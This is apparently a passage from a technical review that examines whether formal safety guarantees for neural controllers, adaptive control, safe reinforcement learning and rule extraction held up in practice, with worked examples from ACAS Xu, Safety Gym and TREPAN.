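Reluplex works on networks whose neurons replace negative sums with zero. To prove a property, it searches for an input that violates it:

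1. Write each neuron's sum and its output as two separate unknowns, and add the allowed inputs and the forbidden output as conditions.
2. Find values that satisfy all the linear equations, ignoring for now the rule that a neuron's output is its sum or zero, whichever is larger. The simplex method, a standard technique for linear problems, does this efficiently.
3. Pick a neuron whose two values break the rule, correct one of them, and repair any equation that this upsets.
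4. If the same neuron has needed five corrections, split the problem into two cases, one where its sum is negative and one where it is positive.
5. Stop when some set of values satisfies everything, which gives a counterexample, or when every case leads to a contradiction, which proves the property.

Splitting on all 300 neurons at the start would produce 2^300 cases, or about 10^90. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the neurons tightened the limits on the remaining values enough to settle the rest.

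Reluplex checked ten properties of the networks. Property 5, for example, requires the network to advise "strong right" if the intruder is near and approaching from the left. Reluplex proved six of the ten on every network tested, including Property 3, which it proved on 42 networks in about eight hours. It proved Property 1 on 41 networks and ran out of time on four, and it reached no result on Property 7.

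Properties 2 and 8 were false. Property 2, which states that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower, failed on 35 of 36 networks. Katz and colleagues reported that these failures were later judged acceptable, because the networks are meant to favour whatever they advised a second earlier. So the specification was wrong, or at least stricter than anyone wanted. The failures also mean that an example in their introduction, that the system always advises "clear of conflict" if the intruder is far enough away, can hold for only some of the 45 networks.

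Reluplex used double-precision arithmetic, and Katz and colleagues stated that their checks on rounding error did not guarantee soundness. But nobody seems to have found a false proof among these results. A larger limitation is that all ten properties are open-loop, meaning they cover the network's outputs for given inputs and not how the controlled system behaves over time.

*Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks*, a 2018 paper by members of the same group, describes the results as "safety properties" of a network used as a controller. That description is fair, but a reader could mistake it for a claim that the controller was safe. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) still cites the results, also fairly, as a sign that the technique has potential for real-world networks.

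### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove the closed-loop property itself. They counted it as a collision if the aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation, which aviation engineers call a near mid-air collision. Simulating forwards from every possible start would be hopeless, so they began with the collisions:

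1. Divide all collision states into small blocks by position, speed and heading, and pair each block with each possible last advisory. The first attempt had 1,267,200 blocks.
2. Take one block and run the equations of motion backwards for one second. This gives every state from which the last advisory would have led into the block. The calculation is exact, because motion at a fixed turn rate is a linear transformation of the positions and velocities.
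3. Round those earlier states to a grid, run the networks on each grid point, and keep only the states where the system would really have given that advisory.
4. Repeat from the states that remain. If none remain, no path leads to that block. If the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart (10 nautical miles), they are outside the system's range, and the search has found a complete path from a legitimate start to a collision.
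5. Replay that start with the original networks and no rounding. If the aircraft miss each other, use a finer grid and search again.

Bak and Tran made assumptions that favoured the system. The intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft obeys each advisory instantly and exactly. Real conditions would be much harder, so a proof of safety under these assumptions is weaker. But a collision under them is stronger evidence against the system, because pilot delay or sensor noise could not have caused it.

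The search covered speeds of 100 to 1,200 feet per second for the controlled aircraft and 0 to 1,200 for the intruder, the ranges used to train the networks. It usually found a collision in less than a minute, and the collisions also occurred with the original networks.

In one case, the aircraft is flying at 140 feet per second when an intruder approaches from the side at 1,113 feet per second. The system advises a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range and keeps the aircraft turning for nearly a minute, but the intruder still passes within 309 feet. Each advisory looks reasonable on its own. Bak and Tran suggest that the system needed a longer range or an advisory that means "do not turn".

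In a worse case, an intruder came from behind at 1,100 feet per second, on a path the slower aircraft had already left. Based on their starting positions and speeds, the two would have passed about 4,300 feet apart if neither had turned. The system turned the slower aircraft back into the intruder's path, and they came within 254 feet of each other.

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, who included both Bak and Tran, had earlier proved that five of the same networks, the ones for level flight, kept the aircraft apart in all ten scenarios they tried. The two results are compatible, despite appearing opposite, because the ten scenarios together covered a tiny part of the operating range. Each scenario fixed the speeds and roughly fixed the starting positions. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues said they did not intend complete coverage. They also had the networks update every two seconds, while Bak and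 Tran had them update every second.

### A proof at high speed, and its limits

Many of the collisions involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried restricting the system's own aircraft to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. They proved that no collision occurs under this restriction. The proof checked 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes.

The safety proof applies to a version of the system that rounds its inputs to a grid before running the networks. Bak and Tran point out that the original system could be unsafe even if the rounded version is safe. They see the rounded version as a possible design in its own right, since it behaves like a large lookup table and their method works for a network of any size. Using that design would require installing the rounding on the aircraft.

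The proof also checks for collisions only once per second. If two aircraft fly head-on toward each other, each at 1,200 feet per second, the distance between them shrinks by 2,400 feet between checks. The danger zone is 1,000 feet across, so they could cross it between two checks. Bak and Tran note that known methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

The original system allows a collision at 964.1 feet per second, just below the proved range. In this collision, the aircraft are also converging in altitude, and their separation at the critical moment is 498.5 feet, only 1.5 feet inside the limit.

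The simulation may also have used the wrong networks. Bak and Tran list 50 seconds as one of the nine values for the time until loss of vertical separation, and their record of the flight shows the networks switching accordingly. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues list 40 seconds instead, as does *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification* (Sheikhi and Bak, 2023). If 40 is correct, the simulated aircraft used the wrong network for about ten of the 75 seconds, which could easily change the result by 1.5 feet. The error could also affect the part of the high-speed proof that covers changing altitudes. The level-flight collisions don't depend on this value.

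### Why simulation had missed so much

Bak and Tran also ran 1.5 million random encounters under the same favourable assumptions, and repeated this 100 times to average out chance. The table compares the results with those of the backward search:

| | Level flight | Converging altitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Average collisions per 1.5 million random runs | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Highest own speed in any simulated collision (ft/s) | 452.3 | 343.0 |
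| Highest own speed in a collision found by backward search (ft/s) | 881.6 | 964.1 |

When the two aircraft's altitudes were converging, 1.5 million simulations would most likely have produced no collisions. Even 150 million simulations of each kind produced no collision in which the controlled aircraft flew faster than 453 feet per second. The slowest intruder in any simulated level-flight collision flew at 927.6 feet per second, but the backward search found a collision with an intruder flying at 390.1. In that encounter, the advice switches from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, when the intruder passes directly behind the controlled aircraft and its measured angle jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. Bak and Tran think this jump is the likely cause.

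Sheikhi and Bak later ran a million random level-flight encounters and found about eight collisions, if their figures are percentages, as the column headings indicate. The earlier rate was similar, at 11 per million. When the intruder turned steadily instead of flying straight, the number of collisions rose to between about 410 and 600.

A reasonable defence of the system is that its designers judged it by how much it reduces near collisions on average, compared with flying without it, in encounters drawn from models of real air traffic. In earlier simulations of this kind, which included sensor noise and imperfect control, the estimated probability of a near collision was about one in 10,000. No system could prevent every collision, since a faster intruder can collide deliberately. Many of the collisions Bak and Tran found also involve a slow aircraft and an intruder near the speed of sound,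 which must be rare. They acknowledge in their paper's title that the networks came from an early prototype, so their result doesn't show that any later version of ACAS Xu is unsafe.

A good average can still include failures like the tail-chase case. A system that prevents a hundred collisions and causes one scores well, but engineers would still want to fix the fault that caused the one. Bak and Tran tested the networks but not the table, so their results don't show whether the compression introduced the faults or the table already had them.

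Reluplex's guarantee still holds, but in a narrower form. Every collision is consistent with the properties that Katz and colleagues proved, but correct single answers from the network did not ensure a safe flight.

### A racing car with a faulty view of the walls

Closed-loop proofs for ACAS Xu use a model of how aircraft move and what their sensors measure. In 2020, Radoslav Ivanov and colleagues published a case study that tested this kind of model against a physical machine, a small autonomous racing car turning a corner in a corridor. The car's neural network received distances to the walls from a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser beams.

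The researchers trained about a dozen networks, tried to prove that each would get the car round the corner without hitting a wall, and then used them to drive the car. The verifier could handle only a few dozen of the more than a thousand beams in a typical scan, so the networks had to steer with much less information than the sensor could supply.

The proofs were a good guide to which networks drove safely where the surroundings closely matched the model, but the car crashed more often elsewhere. In the model, every lidar beam reached a wall and gave roughly the right distance. In the real corridor, some beams hit reflective surfaces and did not return properly, so the lidar reported open space where there was a wall. The network then steered using false measurements that the proofs did not cover.

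The guarantee failed because an assumption about the world was wrong, which is a different problem from the one with Reluplex. The specification was the right one, since it concerned the car's path rather than individual steering commands. A better verifier would not have helped unless someone had first added missing beams to the model. The experiment was small and used one kind of car, but it is unusual in checking a closed-loop proof on real hardware.

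### Learned Lyapunov functions

The aircraft and car proofs cover every possible path, but only for a limited time. A Lyapunov function can support a claim about all future time. It assigns each state a number, like the height of a ball in a bowl. The number is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else, and it falls whenever the system moves. A system with such a function will settle at the target if it starts low enough in the bowl to stay in the region where these conditions hold.

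Suppose a system's position x changes at a rate of −x, so it moves towards zero. The function V = x² works because V changes at a rate of 2x × (−x) = −2x², which is negative everywhere except at x = 0.

Finding V by hand is hard for complicated systems. In *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2019), Ya-Chien Chang, Nima Roohi and Sicun Gao proposed training a neural network to serve as V, together with the controller. A solver looks for states that violate the conditions and adds them to the training data. The procedure stops when the solver can't find any more, and the researchers called the resulting system provably stable.

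Their check left out a small region around the target. In the example above, V falls at a rate of 2 when x is 1, but only 0.000002 when x is 0.001. A solver that allows for numerical errors can't distinguish the smaller rate from zero. If it skips every x below 0.01, the proof shows that the system comes close to the target and stays near it, but not that it settles there, so the original claim was slightly too strong. Later methods covered the missing region with a separate argument, which works because a linear approximation of the system is accurate enough near the target.

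This restriction matters less than the one in the racing-car study, because staying very near the target is good enough for most machines. But a Lyapunov proof also depends on the equations of motion, and it would likewise offer no guarantee if a sensor behaved differently from the model.

### What closed-loop verification covers in 2026

A yearly workshop called ARCH compares tools for closed-loop verification. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, describe five tools and 12 test problems with neural network controllers. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe four of the same tools on the same 12 problems. Some had become faster, but the set of problems they could solve was essentially unchanged. These are some of the 2026 results:

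| Problem | Property | Time covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | Keep a safe distance when the car ahead brakes | 5 s | Proved by all four tools |
| Quadrotor | Reach and hold a set height | 5 s | Proved by two tools |
| VerticalCAS | Avoid another aircraft by climbing or descending | 10 s | Safe in 3 of 8 cases, unsafe in 5 |
| Cart and pole | Balance the pole at the centre of the track | 10 s | Proved by one tool, for a smaller range of starts |
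| Spacecraft docking | Obey a speed limit that tightens near the target | 40 s | Unsolved |

The ranges of starting states are narrow. On the cart and pole, the only tool that succeeded reduced each of the four starting ranges to 40% of its width, which leaves about 2.6% of the original combinations. For the quadrotor, one tool took almost an hour, and another succeeded only after shrinking the starting ranges by a factor of 100.

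VerticalCAS is a system related to ACAS Xu that advises pilots on altitude. Pilots have some freedom in how hard they accelerate, so its eight cases combine four initial rates of descent with two assumptions about the pilot's choice. At an initial rate of 22.5 feet per second, the system is safe if the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration but unsafe if the pilot always chooses the one that brings the aircraft closer together, so a guarantee for this system has to include an assumption about what the pilot will do.

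How often the controller updates can matter as much. In a pendulum-balancing problem, the network updates its push every 0.05 seconds and holds it steady in between. Three tools proved that the pendulum stays within the allowed angles during the second half of a one-second run. A fourth tool, immrax, models the network as updating continuously, and it found a starting state from which the pendulum reaches the allowed angles too late. Both results can be right because they concern different systems. The tables in both reports show the same disagreement for a problem of controlling a rotating body's orientation, although the accompanying text states that immrax verified it.

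None of the test controllers has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers. Even small networks can be hard to verify. Each ACAS Xu network has only 300 neurons, but errors in the calculated range of states can grow every time the controller acts, and a system that switches between networks adds more cases to check. Some researchers instead verify decision trees trained to imitate a network, because trees are easier to analyse. All these proofs assume fixed weights, so they do not cover controllers that keep learning.

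Sheikhi and Bak proposed the full closed-loop ACAS Xu problem as a test for this competition in 2023, with seven easier versions leading up to it. They called the full version "currently out of reach" for verification tools. It was not among the 12 problems in 2025 or 2026.

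## Did safety theorems for systems that learn while acting hold in practice?

The networks in the last section had fixed weights. A guarantee for a system that keeps learning while it acts has to cover the learning as well as the machine. Control engineers proved theorems of this kind around 1980, and reinforcement learning researchers published several more in 2017.

### What the stability proofs assumed

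An adaptive controller adjusts its own settings as it runs, which helps when engineers don't know exactly how a machine will respond. In one common design, they specify a reference model, which is the response they want. For a simple machine, the controller computes its command u from the target r and the measured output y:

> u = k_r × r + k_y × y

The error e is the output minus the reference model's output. The parameter k_y changes at the rate −y × e, and k_r at the rate −r × e.

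By 1980, several groups had proved that controllers that learn while acting are stable from any starting state. Their proofs assumed that the designer knew the machine's relative degree, which is roughly the number of successive lags between a command and its effect, and an upper limit on the complexity of its equations. *Adaptive Control* (2024), a textbook, adds that for a related design, the designer must know whether a positive command pushes the output up or down. The groups' proofs also left out persistent disturbances.

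Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1982) objected in *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* that no real machine meets these conditions, because every machine has some fast dynamics that nobody has modelled and picks up disturbances such as mains hum.

### The Rohrs counterexample

Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, simulated a machine with two lags that the designer had missed. In engineers' notation, where s stands for the rate of change:

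> assumed machine: 2/(s + 1)
>
> actual machine: 2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229)

The lags left out of the assumed machine die out about 15 times faster than the main one, so the two machines respond almost identically to slow commands, but they differ under strong feedback. With k_y held fixed, the assumed machine is stable for any value below 0.5, however negative. The actual machine is stable only between about −17 and 0.5, and nothing in the update rule keeps k_y in that range.

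When the target is zero, the reference model's output is also zero, so the error equals y and k_y changes at the rate −y². This means k_y can only fall, and a constant disturbance keeps it falling by keeping y away from zero. With the simulation's starting value of −0.65 and a disturbance of 3, k_y should reach −17 after roughly 800 seconds. In the simulation, the output seemed to settle for a long time before the system became unstable.

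Rohrs and colleagues found the same drift with a constant target and an oscillating disturbance, at every frequency they tried. The time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains in the output, so if that disturbance is halved, the system still fails but takes four times as long.

An oscillating target can make the system fail faster. At about 2.6 cycles per second, the controlled machine responds half a cycle late, so the corrections reinforce the error. A target oscillating at that frequency made the system unstable within 20 seconds, while a slightly larger oscillation at half the frequency did not.

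The counterexample did not refute the theorems, because its machine had a different relative degree from the one they assumed and the proofs did not cover disturbances. But every physical machine departs from the theorems' assumptions in the same ways, so the counterexample severely narrowed where they applied. In 1982, Rohrs and colleagues concluded that the algorithms could not be used for practical adaptive control. The 1985 version is slightly milder, warning against using them "with confidence" on machines with unmodelled dynamics and acknowledging that a sufficiently varied target may help.

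### Robust adaptive control

In a commentary printed with the 1985 paper, the control theorist Karl Johan Åström offered a different explanation. A constant target contains only enough information to determine one parameter, but the controller was adjusting two, so they could drift together without much effect on the output. A target that varies slowly and strongly enough would determine both. If the target doesn't vary this way, engineers can add small test signals or switch the adaptation off, and Åström noted that several practical systems already did something similar. Rohrs and colleagues accepted that varied targets help, but warned that the system might then tolerate only an extremely small amount of modelling error.

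Other researchers changed the update rule. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) lists more than a dozen contributions between 1979 and 1992. One widely used change, called projection, stops each parameter at a limit set in advance. In the example, a limit of −10 would stop the drift before it reached −17. To set the limits, the designer has to know a range that contains good settings and that the actual machine can tolerate.

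Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, proved that projection keeps all signals bounded for any target, for a class of unmodelled dynamics that includes the Rohrs example. Their proof covers only machines that the designer models with a single lag. The guarantee is also weaker than that of the original theorems, since a bounded error need not shrink to zero. They describe most of the earlier replies as qualitative or local (valid only near some operating condition).

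Progress on more general guarantees was slow. In 2011, *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, by Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, still described robustness to unmodelled dynamics as a long-standing problem. It offered a solution for linear systems whose internal state can be fully measured. A 1988 result covers a more general case, but according to *Robust Online Control with Model Misspecification* (2021), its bounds grow so fast with the uncertainty that they guarantee only "a negligible amount of robustness".

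### Constrained Policy Optimization

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions. Researchers can add a safety constraint by assigning a numerical cost, such as 1 for every step in an unsafe state, and limiting its expected total.

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, presented an algorithm, CPO, with "guarantees for near-constraint satisfaction at each iteration". The difficulty is that the agent has to predict the cost of a new policy from data collected with the old one, which may visit different states. They proved a limit on how wrong the prediction can be:

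> expected cost of new policy ≤ d + √(2δ) × γ × ε / (1 − γ)²

Here d is the permitted cost, and δ limits how much the policy can change in one update. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1 and makes later costs count for less. The term ε is the largest change in expected cost, up or down, from any state if the agent uses the new policy for one step and the old one afterwards.

In the experiments, γ was 0.995 and δ was 0.01, so the limit is d + 5,630ε. If every step is unsafe and costs 1, the discounted total is 200. With a permitted cost d of 10, the theorem therefore allows every step to be unsafe unless ε is below about 0.034. Nobody can compute ε for a large problem because it is a maximum over all states.

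The program also differs from the algorithm in the theorem. Achiam and colleagues first derived an update that would satisfy the constraint exactly, but it would have changed the policy too slowly. CPO takes larger steps and accepts the weaker bound above. The code then:

1. replaces the reward and cost with straight-line approximations, and the measure of policy change with a quadratic one;
2. estimates all of these from a sample of the agent's experience;
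3. reduces the step until the sample suggests that the constraint holds;
4. switches to an update that only lowers the cost if approximation errors have already led to a violation it can't otherwise correct.

Achiam and colleagues acknowledged these gaps and added a safety margin in most experiments by also counting the predicted risk of entering an unsafe state toward the limit. CPO then stayed close to the limit in all their simulated tasks. They compared it with a Lagrangian method, which raises the penalty for unsafe behaviour when the agent exceeds the limit and lowers it when the agent is below the limit. That method was usually within the limit by the end of training but often exceeded it earlier.

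### What Safety Gym measured

Two years later, Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested CPO on Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots reach goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazards. The 18 tasks with constraints allowed an average of 25 unsafe steps in each 1,000-step episode. The table gives averages relative to PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores the constraint:

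| Algorithm | Reward | Cost above the limit, end of training | Cost per step, all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO with Lagrangian penalty | 0.240 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO with Lagrangian penalty | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

On a task where PPO averaged 75 unsafe steps, a score of 0.593 would mean about 55 unsafe steps, more than twice the limit. CPO violated the constraint on "virtually all" of the tasks. The Lagrangian methods, which have no guarantee for each update, came much closer to the limit and were safer over the whole of training, but they collected far less reward.

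Ray and colleagues blamed approximation errors and inferred that these tasks were harder than the ones in the 2017 paper. They left out the risk predictor that had provided the safety margin, so the comparison doesn't show how the complete 2017 method would have performed. They ran each algorithm only three times per task and tuned the settings by hand. Still, Achiam worked on both papers, and the later one states that its result contradicts the earlier one.

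The Safety Gym results did not disprove the theorem behind Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), because its bound is loose and the program only approximates the update that the theorem describes. The benchmark also counted all unsafe steps equally, whereas the theorem gives later ones less weight. Researchers continued to build on both. *GUARD* (2023) extends Safety Gym, and OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms* includes CPO in a larger collection of algorithms.

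### Shields

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) put a separate program, the shield, between the agent and its environment. The shield blocks any action that could lead to a violation of a safety rule, so they didn't have to prove anything about the learning algorithm. They build the shield by treating safety as a game between it and the environment. The environment may do anything that a simplified model allows, and the shield wins if it keeps the system out of unsafe states. A program works out in advance the states from which the shield can always win, and the shield permits only actions that are certain to lead to one of them.

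The paper's example is a 100-litre water tank. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second when the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out per second whether it is open or closed. The valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. Opening it could add 6 litres before it can close again, so the shield blocks the agent from opening it when the level is above 93 litres. An untrained agent can then try any action without making the tank overflow.

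The guarantee holds only if the model includes everything the environment can do. If the real inflow can reach 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 could bring the level to 102. The proof does not cover this case. In the game, any departure by the environment from the model counts as a win for the shield.

In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) tested how a later kind of shield performs when its model is wrong. This shield keeps the probability of a violation below a set level, but it must be given the probability of each outcome of an action. When they estimated these probabilities from small or moderate samples, the agents frequently fell short of the required safety level.

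An action that has caused no accident in 100 trials has an estimated accident rate of zero, but a 95% confidence interval extends to 3.6%. The repaired shield computes such an interval for every outcome and plans for the worst case within those intervals. In the experiments, it met the required safety level wherever it could be built. With too few samples, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the requirement. The shield also requires the user either to know which outcomes are possible or to assume a minimum probability for each, because no amount of data can show that an unseen outcome is impossible.

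These experiments covered six small simulated environments, with three training runs each and 15 test episodes to measure safety. Even 45 episodes without a violation would rule out only violation rates above about 6%, so the experiments can reveal a shield that fails often but provide only weak evidence that a shield is safe.

### Exploring with a statistical model

In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) let the agent learn how the machine moves as it explores. They combined a Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches a margin of uncertainty to each prediction, with a Lyapunov function V, the bowl-like measure from the last section. The method treats a region as safe only if V falls from every point in it, even in the worst case within the margin. It checks a grid of points and requires V to fall by an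 extra amount at each one to cover the gaps between them.

Suppose V is 0.50 now, the model predicts 0.46 ± 0.02 for the next step, and the grid requires an extra drop of 0.01. The worst case is 0.48, which is below the required 0.49, so the point passes. But if the prediction is off by 0.05, V could rise to 0.51 and the machine could be moving away from safety.

The theorem excludes such errors by assuming that, with a stated probability, the true motion stays within the margin for every state and action, however much data the agent has collected. It also assumes that the machine's response changes gradually from one state to the next, and that the engineers supply a Lyapunov function and a controller that is already safe near the target. Berkenkamp and colleagues write that safe learning of this kind is impossible without further assumptions.

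In their experiment, the method improved a controller for a simulated pendulum without letting the pendulum fall. This is encouraging, but a test on one simulated machine provides little evidence about what happens when the margins are too narrow. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues note that such guarantees depend on the Gaussian process's initial assumptions and on a Lyapunov function that is hard to construct in practice.

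### How the two kinds of theorem compare

The adaptive control theorems made a strong prediction, so a simulation of a simple machine was enough to show that they did not apply to real machines. CPO's theorem is much harder to contradict because it allows such large violations, but that also meant it gave users little protection. Shielding has the more useful guarantee if a reliable model is available, since it holds even while the agent behaves badly.

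The evidence for both adaptive control and safe reinforcement learning comes mainly from simulations. Rohrs and colleagues showed that published adaptive control algorithms could become unstable, but did not measure how often controllers failed in service, where engineers often added safeguards that weren't part of the theorems. Safety Gym tested algorithms on simulated robots, so its results don't show how often CPO would break a safety limit on a real one.

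## What did a fidelity score for extracted rules promise?

The claims described so far are about how a learned system behaves, but in the 1990s researchers also made claims about descriptions of such systems. They turned a trained network into a set of rules or a decision tree that people could read, and reported the fidelity, which is how often the two gave the same answer. Fidelity measures agreement only on the inputs that someone tested, so a score of 95% doesn't mean that the rules are the network's reasoning with a few details missing.

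### Why researchers extracted rules

Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, warned that networks might never reach their full potential without some way of explaining their answers. They compared the existing extraction methods on several criteria, which *Understanding the data* lists:

- expressive power, meaning the types of rules a method can produce;
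- accuracy, or how often the rules give the correct answer;
- fidelity to the network;
- consistency, or whether networks retrained on the same task yield rules that agree;
- comprehensibility;
- translucency, or whether the method examines individual neurons or only the network's answers.

Accuracy and fidelity can conflict, because rules with perfect fidelity repeat all the network's mistakes. Someone who wants to predict what the network will do needs those mistakes reproduced, even though they make the rules less accurate.

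### TREPAN

The best-known method of the period is TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik (1996) presented in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. It treats the network as a black box and builds a decision tree from its answers:

1. Have the network label all the training examples, and start with a tree that is a single leaf.
2. Pick the leaf where a split could raise fidelity most. TREPAN multiplies the estimated share of inputs that reach the leaf by the share of those on which tree and network disagree.
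3. Gather at least 1,000 labelled examples for that leaf. If too few training examples reach it, make up new ones and have the network label them.
4. Choose the question that best separates the labels. It can take the form "do at least two of these three conditions hold?"
5. Leave a new branch as a leaf if, with 95% confidence, the network gives the same label to at least 95% of the inputs that reach it. Otherwise, put it in the queue for splitting.
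6. Stop when the queue is empty or the tree contains 15 questions.

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four tasks, and compared it with C4.5, a standard program that learns a tree directly from the training data. All figures are percentages:

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.8 | 94.1 |
| Promoters (DNA that starts the copying of a gene) | 90.6 | 84.4 | 87.6 | 85.7 |
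| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1 | 90.3 | 91.4 | 92.4 |
| Congressional voting | 92.2 | 89.2 | 90.8 | 95.9 |

The trees were small and more accurate than C4.5's on every task, although the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. They were an advance for anyone who wanted a readable classifier.

The figures are less encouraging for someone who wants to understand the network's mistakes. On promoters, the tree and the network disagreed on 14.3% of test examples. The task has two classes, so exactly one of them was right whenever they disagreed. Since the network was 3 points more accurate overall, only the network was right on about 8.65% of all examples, and only the tree was right on about 5.65%. The network made mistakes on 9.4% of examples, so the tree failed to reproduce about 60% of those mistakes.

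### What the score can support

Craven and Shavlik measured fidelity on test examples that they had not used to build the tree:

> fidelity = test inputs on which tree and network agree / all test inputs

A fidelity score can support a bound on how often the extracted rules and the network disagree if the test inputs are an independent sample of those the network will receive. Suppose a decision tree and a network agree on all of 1,000 such inputs. If their true rate of disagreement were p, the chance of that result would be (1 − p)^1000, which is below 5% when p is above about 0.3%. So with 95% confidence, the rate is at most about 0.3%. For n tests without a disagreement, the limit is roughly 3/n.

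A disagreement rate of 0.3% can still include many inputs. With 20 yes-or-no features there are 1,048,576 possible inputs, and if the tests sampled evenly from all of them, the rules and the network could still disagree on about 3,100. The bound also applies only to the distribution that the test inputs came from. High fidelity also doesn't imply that the rules have captured anything interesting. If a network answers "yes" to one input in a hundred, the rule "always answer no" has 99% fidelity but is wrong about every input that gets a "yes".

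TREPAN's published scores are even weaker evidence about any single tree. For three of the four tasks, Craven and Shavlik used ten-fold cross-validation, in which they split the data into ten parts and tested on each part after training a network on the other nine. The heart disease data contain 303 patients, so each tree was tested on about 30. Even if a tree agreed with its network on all 30, that would rule out only disagreement rates above 9.5%, at 95% confidence.

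Many of the inputs behind the stopping rule in step 5 are made up, although its stated confidence makes it look more like a guarantee. TREPAN draws each feature's value separately, subject to the questions already asked on that branch, so it can create an 80-year-old patient with the maximum heart rate of a 20-year-old. We can infer little about real patients from the rule if the network treats such combinations differently.

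A stronger claim than a fidelity score was possible at the time. *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* (Thrun, 1995) used validity interval analysis, which tracks the range of values each neuron can take, much as bound propagation does. Craven and Shavlik acknowledged that this method could verify a rule against a network, but objected that it had no way of finding a short set of rules worth verifying.

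### Automata from recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time, each time updating its state, a list of numbers that carries forward what it has read. Many researchers suspected that a trained recurrent network was imitating a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and a rule for moving between them. For example, an automaton that rejects any string containing 000 needs four states, one for each count of consecutive 0s from none to three.

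Watrous and Kuhn, in *Induction of Finite-State Automata Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks*, reported networks that correctly recognised strings of arbitrary length. The networks in *First-Order Recurrent Neural Networks and Deterministic Finite State Automata* (1994) learned from short strings and often classified every test string correctly, at lengths of up to 1,000. There are about 10^301 binary strings of length 1,000, so no test can cover more than a tiny fraction of them. Extracting an automaton seemed to offer a way around this limit, because one can work out what an automaton does with every string.

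To extract an automaton from a neural network, researchers recorded the network's states, grouped similar ones together and treated each group as a state of the automaton. This relied on the hypothesis that a network's states form clusters that match the states of an automaton, as *A Machine Learning Method for Extracting Symbolic Knowledge from Recurrent Neural Networks* later put it. The extracted automaton also depended on how researchers grouped the states. Omlin and Giles noted that their own algorithm could extract several different automata from one network.

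### Kolen's objection

Kolen (1993) argued in *Fool's Gold* that rule extraction can create the structure it reports. Two network states can be treated as one only if they lead to the same outputs for every possible future input. States that are close together may not meet this condition, because some systems magnify small differences.

One of his examples is the rule that doubles a number between 0 and 1 and keeps only the fractional part. The difference between two starting values doubles at each step, so values a millionth apart are about half the range apart after 19 steps. He also simulated a network with three state neurons from 1,000 starting points inside a ball of radius 0.01. The outputs agreed until the seventh step, and by the fiftieth the points had spread over the network's whole range. States in the same group will eventually behave differently, however finely someone divides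 the states of such a network.

His other demonstration used a white dot on a spinning wheel. Suppose an observer checks the dot at regular intervals and writes "r" if it is on the right and "l" if it is on the left. This produces runs of r's followed by runs of l's of nearly the same length. Across wheels of all speeds, these patterns form a language that no finite automaton can recognise, because matching the two lengths requires unlimited counting. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead of two, the language moves into a still more complex class, even though the wheels are the same.

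An extracted automaton may still describe a network very well if the network's states settle into tight clusters, but agreement on test strings cannot establish that the network will follow the automaton indefinitely. Kolen also granted that none of this matters to an engineer who extracts an automaton and then discards the network.

### A proof for networks built by hand

In *Stable Encoding of Large Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Omlin and Giles show that a recurrent network can behave exactly like an automaton if someone chooses its weights for that purpose. They assign one neuron to each state. For each transition, they set the weight that switches on the next state's neuron to a large number H and the weight that switches off the current state's neuron to −H.

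These neurons are never completely off. A neuron that receives no signal outputs 1/(1 + e^(H/2)), which is 0.047 for H = 6 and 0.001 for H = 13.8. If many of these small outputs feed into the same neuron, they could switch it on by mistake, and the error could grow with each symbol. Omlin and Giles proved that this never happens if H is large enough for the size and connections of the automaton. The network and the automaton then accept exactly the same strings, whatever their length.

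For one automaton with 100 states, the theorem required an H of 13.8, but in tests on strings of up to 1,000 symbols, the network made no mistakes with H above 6.2. The paper attributes the difference to the worst case the theorem had to assume, which few automata come near.

The theorem still holds, and it helps that the introduction states its main limit: the paper does not claim "that such a stable representation can be learned". Treating the theorem as evidence about trained networks goes beyond what the paper claims.

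### Perfect scores and simple mistakes

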